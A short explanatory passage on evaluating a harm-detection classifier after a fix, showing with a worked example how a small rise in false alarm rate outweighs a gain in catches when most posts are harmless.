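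The developer should also measure accuracy on ordinary inputs and, for a harm classifier, the false alarm rate at the threshold in use. Small changes in this rate matter because most posts are harmless. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts break the rules, and a repair raises the share of these caught from 75% to 80% but also raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%. For every 1,000 posts, the classifier would catch 2.5 more harmful ones and wrongly flag 9.5 more harmless ones.
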